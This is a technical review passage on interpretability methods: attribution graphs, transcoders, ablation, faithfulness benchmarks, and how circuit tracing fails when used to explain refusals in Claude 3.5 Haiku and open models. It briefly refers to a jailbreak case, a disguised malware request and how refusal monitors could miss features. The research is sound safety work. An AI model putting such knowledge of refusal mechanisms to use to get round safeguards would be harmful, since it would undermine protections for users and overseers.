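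## How well the scores predict interventions across many features

Removing the top-ranked features gives little information about the rest. A stricter test is to ablate every feature in an attribution graph, one at a time, and compare the effects with the scores. Ameisen and colleagues did this in 2025 for graphs built with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

### Ablating every feature

The researchers ablated each feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They then compared three predictors of this change: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its influence score, which also counts indirect paths. Influence was the best predictor and activation the worst. They correlated the logarithm of each predictor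 with the logarithm of the change, so a predictor did well if it got the order of magnitude right.

They also tested the links between features. After ablating a feature, they measured the change in each downstream feature's activation as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence scores was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. (This statistic compares two rankings, and 1 means the same order.) In the example graphs they published, few pairs of features had a high influence score but no effect, or a low score but a large effect.

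A correlation of 0.72 is high enough to shortlist features by influence, but not high enough to skip the ablation. Because influence scores are unsigned, the researchers also dropped the signs of the ablation effects. The test therefore doesn't show whether the graphs correctly predict the direction of an effect, which matters a lot for refusals.

Scores for larger parts of a model can predict interventions better. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores the components of Pythia-6.9B by how strongly they affect later attention heads or MLPs, summed over 1,000 sentences. The researchers then removed each component's contribution from the input to either the later heads or the later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Over 156 cuts, the within-layer Spearman correlation between the scores and this increase in error was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. This is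 probably easier than predicting one feature's effect on one prompt, because many quirks of individual prompts average out.

*FlyHack* (2026) ablated every connection in models of the fly's visual system and compared the results with attribution scores. Both integrated gradients and attribution patching ranked important connections highly, whichever baseline the ablation used. But the sizes of the scores were meaningful only if the score and the ablation used the same baseline.

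Both methods also missed some of the 20 most important connections, ranking them outside their top 40. About half of the missed connections were inhibitory (44% for integrated gradients and 50% for attribution patching). A search for the causes of a refusal could similarly miss features that suppress refusal.

Tests on sparse autoencoder features need another control. Researchers often ablate a feature by encoding the model's activity, setting the feature's activation to zero and decoding the result. The measured effect then includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error as well as the effect of the ablation. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore compare each ablation with a run that encodes and decodes without changing any feature.

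### Constrained patching

Cross-layer features are harder to ablate because each one writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the MLP at layer 3 depends partly on the output of layer 2. If a researcher subtracts the feature's contribution at both layers during a normal run, layer 3 loses that contribution twice, once through the subtraction and once because its MLP responds to the change at layer 2.

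Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what each MLP output in the range would be without the feature. They hold the outputs at these values and let the MLPs after the range run normally. They keep attention patterns fixed throughout.

This design guarantees some of the results. Suppose a killing feature supplies 4 of the 5 units of input to a harmful-request feature, which activates a refusal feature. If the patching range extends to the layer where the harmful-request feature reads its input, removing the killing feature must lower that input from 5 to 1, as the edge weight already implies. The experiment does test whether the refusal feature then weakens, because that depends on how the original model's later MLPs respond.

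Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also affects how to interpret the correlation of 0.72. They ablated each feature over three consecutive layers, starting from the layer where it reads its input. For downstream features that read within those layers, much of the agreement between scores and interventions follows from the method. Separate correlations for near and distant pairs of features would be more informative.

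A short range misses what the feature writes to later layers, but a range that covers every layer fixes all the MLP outputs and leaves no reaction to test.

The alternative, *iterative patching*, recomputes the transcoder's features at each layer in the range, so it includes the change's knock-on effects there. However, it includes them only as the replacement model computes them, and errors can build up from repeated encoding and decoding. Iterative patching is the default in the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues, and constrained patching is an option. Two papers that report "ablating a feature" may therefore describe different experiments.

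### Layers, groups and steering strengths

In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output, and set each feature to the negative of its original activation or to a more negative value. There are good reasons for these choices, but they also make it easier to confirm a hypothesis.

No single range captures a cross-layer feature's whole effect, so it makes sense to try several. But the largest of several measurements tends to be an overestimate. If a feature's effects at ten layers were noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest would still average about 1.5. Running the same search on random features would show how large an effect to expect from the search alone.

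Changing a whole group of features at once compensates for the small effect of each one. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", the group for putting "D" first contained six features. But changing a group can have the predicted effect even if most of its features contribute nothing, so a successful test supports the group's label without showing that each feature belongs in the group.

Moving an activation from 4 to −4 changes it by twice as much as removing the feature, but even that was sometimes too little. Reversing the one feature for putting "A" in the middle of "DAG" had only a minor effect, and the researchers saw a clear effect only at −5 times its original activation. As with the interventions on Haiku's refusals, this is probably because the features are only part of the mechanism. But in a single case it's hard to rule out that the feature matters little and the large change disrupts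 the model.

A successful prediction is more convincing if it could easily have failed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its graph had separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. The researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. If Haiku was doubling the remaining digit, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The results support the two separate paths but not the doubling explanation of the last digit.

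### Same output, different mechanism

A replacement model can match the original's outputs and still compute them differently. Suppose a model refuses because of a feature for weapons, and a feature for explosives is always active at the same strength as the weapons feature in the training text. A transcoder could learn to produce the refusal from the explosives feature instead. The two models would give the same outputs on that text, but if a researcher removed the weapons feature, the original would stop refusing and the replacement would not.

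A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares the problem to sorting a list. Different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, but if two of them also have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. The note argues that matching the MLP output at every layer does not constrain a transcoder in the same way, and uses a toy problem to show this. The original network computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and the note tests whether a transcoder learns the same two steps.

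CLTs can also hide intermediate steps, as the Copenhagen example suggested. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, probably because fewer features are active when a feature writes the final result directly, without an intermediate feature. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. According to the LessWrong version, which describes the work as a one-week research sprint, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

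*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a substitute is first an explanation of the substitute. Interventions help because the researchers take the features from the transcoder but measure the effect on the original model.

Even the rate at which a replacement model picks the same top token as the original depends heavily on the test. The rate was only about 50% for Anthropic's research model, but 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). Anthropic's deliberately difficult prompts may explain part of the gap.

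A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good match either. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), removing one term from the training objective left the reconstruction error very low but made the outputs diverge more when researchers swapped in transcoder layers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, keeping only the most active MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B, plus a small trained correction, matched the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately.

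### Measuring mechanistic faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness directly by making the same small change in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and comparing the effects. Some changes adjusted an earlier feature, and others added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream.

Let *u* be the resulting change in the original model's activity at some later layer, and *v* the change in the replacement's. Two natural measures of agreement are

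$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

A cosine of 1 means the responses point in the same direction. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. Two responses of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the models' responses seem to differ mainly in direction at this stage, by about 37 degrees. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The match in direction worsened gradually, but the researchers describe the effect on size as potentially catastrophic. They suspect this is because the local replacement model uses fixed divisors in its normalisation steps, whereas the original model recalculates them, which limits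 how far a change can grow.

The direction was slightly less faithful in the largest dictionaries, and the errors in size were worse, even though larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Their error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest ones it grew slightly faster over several layers.

These results seem at odds with the case studies, where most interventions worked as expected. This is probably partly because the case studies used a lenient test, mostly checking whether a group of features moved another group or the output in the expected direction, at the most favourable layer. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but need substantial improvement. For a refusal, a graph is therefore more reliable for identifying which features activate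 each other a layer or two apart than for estimating how strongly a feature near the start affects the final "I".

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests faithfulness without intervening, by comparing an MLP's Jacobian with that of its transcoder. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. *Neuron features*, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder closely match those of a single MLP neuron, scored as high on their own as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

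This is lower than Anthropic's 0.8, but the Jacobian test measures the MLP's response to small changes in every direction, while Anthropic's test measures the whole model's response to particular changes. In Anthropic's test, the residual stream probably carries part of each change forward unaltered in both models.

Neuron features account for over half of the activations in the late layers of several open models, so the result casts doubt on the remaining features rather than on transcoders as a whole. In a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and they were the only features with strong causal effects. A preliminary check of two CLTs also found that the features that made most use of their cross-layer connections tended to resemble neurons least. But the study used base models, so it doesn't show whether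 refusal features are mostly neuron features.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers can also test a circuit as a whole. They keep the parts they think matter, ablate everything else, and check whether the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the *faithfulness* of a circuit *C* within a model *N* as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

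where *m* is the target metric and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −1 with every part ablated and 3 for the circuit, its faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A value above 1 means that the circuit shows the behaviour more strongly than the model does.

*Completeness* means that the circuit contains everything relevant, so ablating it should remove the behaviour. (Integrated gradients and attribution graphs have their own kinds of completeness.) *Minimality* means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

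These tests can conflict. Suppose a weapons feature and a poison feature are both active, and either is enough to cause a refusal. A circuit with only the weapons feature is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the model still refuses when that feature is removed. Adding the poison feature makes the circuit complete, but then removing either feature alone changes nothing, so a simple test of minimality would reject both.

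Circuits small enough to understand often leave a lot out. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an approach that selects SAE features by estimated effect and scores the resulting circuits for faithfulness and completeness. The circuits its developers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* warns that searching only for small circuits that perform well can produce misleading explanations. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit whose computations resemble the model's may not follow the same algorithm.

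The scores also depend on how the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method, as Ameisen and colleagues recount. In the bomb and cake example, a circuit that wrongly omits the feature for step-by-step instructions can look faithful if the researcher replaces the omitted parts' values with those from the cake prompt, but not if the researcher sets them to zero. Both scores are valid, but the first measures how well the circuit explains why the model refuses the bomb request rather than the cake request, while the second measures how well it explains why the model refuses at all.

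### Benchmarks for attribution methods

The MIB benchmark makes comparisons fairer by fixing the models, prompts and replacement values. It also avoids choosing one circuit size. Each method ranks the model's parts, and the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness at share *k*, the two main scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

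A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits perform the task well. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means they favor the right answer about as strongly as the full model does. The table gives CMD on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name.

| How connections were scored | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
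| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching, swapped values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, swapped values | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Exact patching, swapped values | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

Gradient-based scores did far better than chance. Scores based on swapped values mostly did best, partly because the benchmark also tests circuits by swapping in values from another prompt. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than the estimates on Qwen, even though it measures the effect of each connection directly. One reason may be that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. Another is that the exact effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

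Both scores have flaws. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding components that oppose the behaviour. The method ranks these components highly because their effects are strong, and small circuits that include them perform poorly. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) likewise found that ranking connections by absolute score can select too many with negative scores. It also treats an unstable sign as possible evidence that a score is noisy.

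CPR has the opposite problem, because it rewards circuits that exaggerate the behaviour. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train their scores instead of calculating them from gradients. At each step, their method picks a random circuit size, mostly replaces the components outside the top-scoring group of that size with values from another prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. In September 2026 it led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so 5.6 means these circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does.

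The paper discusses this flaw and adds a measure of how often small circuits still prefer the right answer. The trained scores and integrated gradients were close on that measure, and which did better depended on the kind of component. The trained scores differed from the weaker gradient methods' scores mainly for MLP blocks, and hardly at all for attention heads. This is a concern for work on refusal features, since transcoders explain the MLPs.

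Another part of MIB tests whether researchers can change one concept in a model's computation by giving selected features the values they had on another prompt. When the concept was the answer to a multiple-choice science question, this worked in Gemma 2 2B 70% of the time with SAE features and 82% with the ordinary dimensions of the same activity, averaged over layers. A method that used the intended concept as a training signal reached 88%. MIB has no refusal tasks, and researchers know the correct answer in advance for all the tasks it does have. A comparable benchmark for refusals would need pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model should refuse, and a metric that covers more than the first token.

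## Documented failures of attribution and tracing

Researchers can tell when a method fails on MIB's tasks because they know the right answers in advance. They have no known right answer for a refusal, and a graph that lacks the decisive step can look as complete as one that contains it. This can happen even with a well-chosen target, an unsaturated score and a faithful replacement model. Many of the best-documented cases come from Anthropic, whose researchers published several of their own failures on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

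### The choice that the graph skipped

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B", and they traced that token back. The main path in the graph starts from a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" and leads to the letter B. This path shows where the model got the letter, but not why it preferred 1945 to 1776.

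The graph fails here because it treats attention patterns as fixed. Some attention heads attended to the correct option and passed on its letter. The graph doesn't explain why they attended to that option, so it leaves out how the model chose its answer.

The gap was obvious because the question tests knowledge of the date. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They say that frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many other cases too.

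The gap is harder to notice in a refusal, because a path from harmful-request features to "I" looks like a full explanation. Lindsey and colleagues noticed it in the jailbreak where Haiku began to comply and then refused, but only because suppressing the new-sentence features had different effects when attention was frozen and when it was free to change. Similarly, a making-a-bomb feature caused an immediate refusal only when attention was free to change. With attention frozen, as it usually is in constrained patching, the same experiment would have suggested that the feature couldn't cause a refusal.

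Running each intervention both ways is a sensible check on any traced refusal. It can show that attention matters, but not which heads are involved or why they attend where they do.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Anthropic's early attempts to fill this gap had mixed results. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) describes training SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and adding those features to the graphs. The new nodes showed the layer and token where information arrived, but people could often guess them from the old graph, and they didn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. The researchers also found evidence that models spread a single attention behaviour over several heads, so inspecting heads one at a time can be misleading. When they tied each attention feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many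 active features for the same accuracy.

A more direct solution came in July 2025 from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Leaving out details such as word order, the score is

$$S = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where *x_q* is the residual stream at the token that is looking (the query side), *x_k* is the residual stream at the token it may look at (the key side), and *W_QK* is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If an SAE splits each vector into features with activations *a* and directions *v*, the score becomes

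$$S = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on each side. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*. They add up to the score exactly, but with 100 active features at each token, every head has 10,000 terms for every pair of tokens.

On the multiple-choice question, the important heads matched "correct answer" features on the key side with signs on the query side that the model was about to give a multiple-choice answer. They also had a weaker tendency to attend to correct answers in general. The researchers tested this by weakening the correct-answer features on option B and injecting them into A or C, and the model's answer shifted accordingly. This fills the original gap but doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The graph suggests that features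 for the end of World War II contribute, but error nodes hide most of that step.

QK attributions break down a token's attention score by feature pair, but the attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose the correct option scores 4 and the other two score 1 each. The softmax gives the correct option 91% of the attention. If one feature pair supplies 3 of its 4 points, removing that pair leaves each option with a third of the attention. A pair that adds 3 points to every option looks equally important in the correct option's attributions, but removing it doesn't change the attention weights. Researchers therefore have to compare attributions across tokens, and Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

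They also need to know which heads carry each edge in the graph. In a model with ten heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can pass through any one head or skip the attention part at each layer, which gives 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The share of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* that passes through head *h* is then

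$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, \alpha_h$$

where *α_h* is the head's attention weight between the two tokens, and *V_h* and *O_h* are the matrices it applies to the information it moves. The drawback is that an MLP now sits between the features, so the links vary with the prompt again, which is the problem that transcoders were meant to solve.

An attribution graph can fail to explain a model's answer if it doesn't show which attention heads carry information between features. Haiku says "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. In both graphs, the features for whether the statement is correct get their input from fairly similar features on the word "banana". The answers differ because different heads carry that input. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow"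 with "red" in the input to those heads, the answer flipped to "No". They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of that.

### How far these explanations reach

A mechanism found on a few prompts may be only part of what a head does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at the answer-selection head on ordinary text in a follow-up, *HeadVis*. None of the examples with the strongest activity were multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that the head finds content the model has marked as relevant, including multiple-choice answers.

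Another head connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The QK attributions for individual examples seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown. A refusal mechanism traced on a handful of requests could also stop working at an unexpected point, and only tests on many more requests would find it.

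Other groups have looked for ways to make attention easier to trace:

- **Replacing the attention layers.** *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a substitute layer, Lorsa, in which each small head writes along a single direction. Performance dropped when the researchers also simplified how the heads choose where to look, so that part may need many dimensions. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia can now make graphs with Lorsa nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each node comes with a list of the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention.
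- **Retraining the model.** Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to use far fewer attention connections. OLMo-7B kept only 0.44% of them, with a slight rise in prediction error (from 2.25 to about 2.29), and circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. But the resulting graph explains the retrained model. If the retraining changed how a model refuses, the graph would be no guide to the original refusal.
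- **Looking for a few dominant interactions.** *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computes the interaction strength of every pair of features in advance. In its example, one pair was much stronger than all the others, which suggests that the long list of pairs may sometimes be short in practice. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small groups of dimensions in which the two sides must match for a head to attend.

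Frozen attention remains common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, leaves the causes of attention to future work and calls them a separate, harder problem. The *CLT-Forge* library by Draye and colleagues also freezes attention, but its developers plan to adopt the retraining approach. The clearest evidence that QK analysis can help with refusals is still the study of withheld answers in Haiku, where the mechanism worked through attention.

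### Refusals that begin at an error node

Ameisen and colleagues also traced Haiku's refusal of a disguised request for malicious software. Refusal features were active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the last part of the graph looked normal. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

This leaves at least two explanations. Haiku may have decoded the request and recognised it as harmful, or it may have reacted to the strange spelling. If it reacted to the spelling, it would probably also refuse harmless text written the same way, as it did when someone spelled out "bomb" in a question about detecting bombs. A researcher could tell the explanations apart without a graph by disguising a harmless request in the same way and checking whether Haiku refuses it.

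Error nodes are visible, unlike missing attention circuits. The researchers weren't surprised to see so many, because the prompt was unlike the text the transcoder was trained on. Unfortunately, people checking a model's safety most want explanations for disguised requests like this one.

Better transcoders reduce the errors only slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, the best design scored 0.04 higher than a per-layer transcoder on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness. These gains are averages, so a design that improves on ordinary text could still fail on an unusual prompt, such as a disguised request.

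Researchers can also build the graph from the model's own MLP neurons. A graph with every neuron has no MLP reconstruction error and a replacement score of 1, but it is far too large to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested smaller graphs with only the most active neurons. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another type of transcoder did not.

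Adding attention features to transcoder graphs to fix the attention gap can make the errors worse. Kamath and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they switched to SAEs on the residual stream.

### Features that stayed off

An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, so it can fail to show why a model did *not* refuse. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about killing a Python process, and a developer wants to know what prevented a refusal. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a refusal feature becomes active if its total input exceeds 2. It receives 4 from a killing feature, 2 from chat-format features and −5 from a programming feature. The total is 1, so the refusal feature is inactive, and the graph omits both the feature and the −5 input that prevented the refusal.

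A researcher who suspects this feature can add it to the graph, and its incoming edges will show the −5. But the researcher has to know which feature to add, and Haiku's transcoder has tens of millions of inactive ones.

Researchers usually solve this by comparing two contrasting prompts. If the user asks how to kill a neighbour, the programming feature is off, the total rises to 6 and the refusal feature appears. Researchers can then study the features active on at least one of the two prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found the inhibited "can't answer" features this way, by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the unknown Michael Batkin.

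Lindsey and colleagues used a similar comparison to investigate why Haiku had not refused the jailbreak sooner. The graphs showed simple copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal, but did not show why the refusal features had stayed off. The researchers therefore compared the activations with those on a plain request that Haiku refused. On the jailbreak, two plausible harm or refusal features were on, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the plain request. This supported the idea that Haiku had not yet connected the topic with a request for instructions. The researchers tested this idea by activating the making-a-bomb feature.

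A contrasting pair works only if the researcher can think of a good second prompt, and it can't reveal a feature that is off in both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating the active features one at a time to see which inactive features switch on, which requires no second prompt. In the Python example, removing the programming feature would raise the total to 6 and reveal the refusal feature. But if a second feature also contributed −5, the total would be −4, and removing either one would raise it only to 1, so the refusal feature would stay off and the search would miss it.

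*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the score of a *linear probe* instead of a token's logit. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the residual stream, and it gives every prompt a score. A graph for a harmfulness probe could therefore show what kept the score low on a request that the model answered. This would explain why the model didn't represent the request as harmful, but a refusal feature might also stay off for other reasons.

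### Features that are too specific

In many graphs, Ameisen and colleagues labelled features by the word they promote, such as "say Austin". To check how general such features are, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They found features that were active on some of the prompts, but none that was active on all twelve. Features tended to be less general in larger transcoders.

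*Feature splitting* occurs when a dictionary divides one concept into several narrower ones. It can lead to *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover, and the general feature is no longer active on them. For example, a feature for US cities might be active on every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have features of their own.

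Both can distort a ranking of refusal features. The scores in the table are invented, and the average covers equal numbers of three kinds of request.

| Feature | Weapons | Poison | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general refusal feature | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After splitting: refusal, weapons | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After splitting: refusal, poison | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After splitting: refusal, fraud | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
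| After absorption: general refusal | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Start of any reply | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A single general refusal feature ranks first. If refusal is split across several features, the feature for starting any reply ranks first instead, even though refusal contributes as much to each request as it did with a single feature. A larger dictionary would make this worse by splitting refusal further. If a weapons feature has absorbed part of the general refusal feature, the general feature still ranks first, but removing it would not affect refusals of weapon requests, and a monitor that tracked only the general feature would miss them.

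Splitting could also affect how researchers sort features into types. Yeo and colleagues counted a feature as a refusal feature only if it was on the list for all seven categories of harm, and classed the rest as harm features. If the dictionary had split refusal by topic, this rule would have classed some narrow refusal features as harm features. The several dozen influential features in Haiku's refusals may also represent a smaller number of mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues point out that two different features can belong to the same mechanism, so the overlap they find between prompts is a lower bound.

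One remedy is to add up the scores of related features before ranking them, as long as they are in the same layer. In the table, the three narrow refusal features would again total 3 on each request. But someone has to decide which features are related. A smaller dictionary would split features less but capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the field needs dictionaries with several levels of generality. They mention "Matryoshka" SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and "meta-SAEs", which are meant to find parts shared by an existing dictionary's features.

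### Wrong labels and hand-made groups

Researchers label most features by reading the texts that activate them most. Arithmetic is an unusually strict test of this method because researchers can check a feature on every problem. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activity of Haiku's features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found many mistakes in their labels. One feature detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They had taken it to mean that the sum ends in 5, which is a later step in the calculation, because a 5 tended to follow it in the texts.

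The equivalent mistake with refusals would be to label a feature "refusal" because the model tends to refuse when it is active, when the feature actually detects one kind of request. There is no complete list of harmful requests to check the label against. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much harder for the "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

Grouping adds another source of error. The researchers grouped features by whichever shared property mattered for their claim, sometimes the texts that activate the features and sometimes the features' effects. Their group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Including it is defensible because it did respond to Jordan on that prompt, but a reader who sees only the group's label would not know that suppressing the group also suppresses something unrelated.

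### Automated labels

Automatic labelling saves time, but it often relies on the same evidence. *CLT-Forge* gives another language model the texts and tokens that activate a feature most and asks it to explain the feature, so it could easily repeat the mistake about sums ending in 5. The labels can also be too vague. When Lin and colleagues applied existing tools to a model trained only on Python code, they got descriptions such as "snippets of code". A labeller written for Python did better, with labels such as "for loop and its iterable". A labeller designed for refusals might separate features that a general one would call "harmful content".

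In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test each feature on new prompts before labelling it. For a graph about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model writes a few similar sentences that vary the concepts. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is". On the new sentences it was active on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital", so the system labelled it "say capital". Fixed rules then group features with the same role and name.

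Birardi and Paulo tested the groups of features in Gemma 2 2B by suppressing those for one state and amplifying those for another, to see whether the answer would change to the second state's capital. They tried to change the answer to Austin, Texas, for 49 states. Automatic groups succeeded for 40 states, and groups that people had made for the Texas graph succeeded for 38. Random features never succeeded, and the features with the highest influence scores succeeded for at most 6. A high influence score alone was therefore a poor guide to which features would change the answer.

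The automatic system used 458 features from the Texas graph, while people had used only 21. But reading a graph by hand can take about two hours, and the system needs 14 to 24 minutes on one processor. The system succeeded on 73% of swaps across all pairs of states, 78% for characters and their books' authors, 42% for products and company founders, and 19% for paintings and painters. All four tasks involve recalling facts, so the results don't show whether the method would work on refusals.

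On three of the four subjects, the random features used as controls suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely produced the intended new answer. Stopping a model from giving its usual reply is apparently easy, so in refusal research a label such as "danger of mixing chemicals" is more convincing if it correctly predicts what the model will say instead of refusing.
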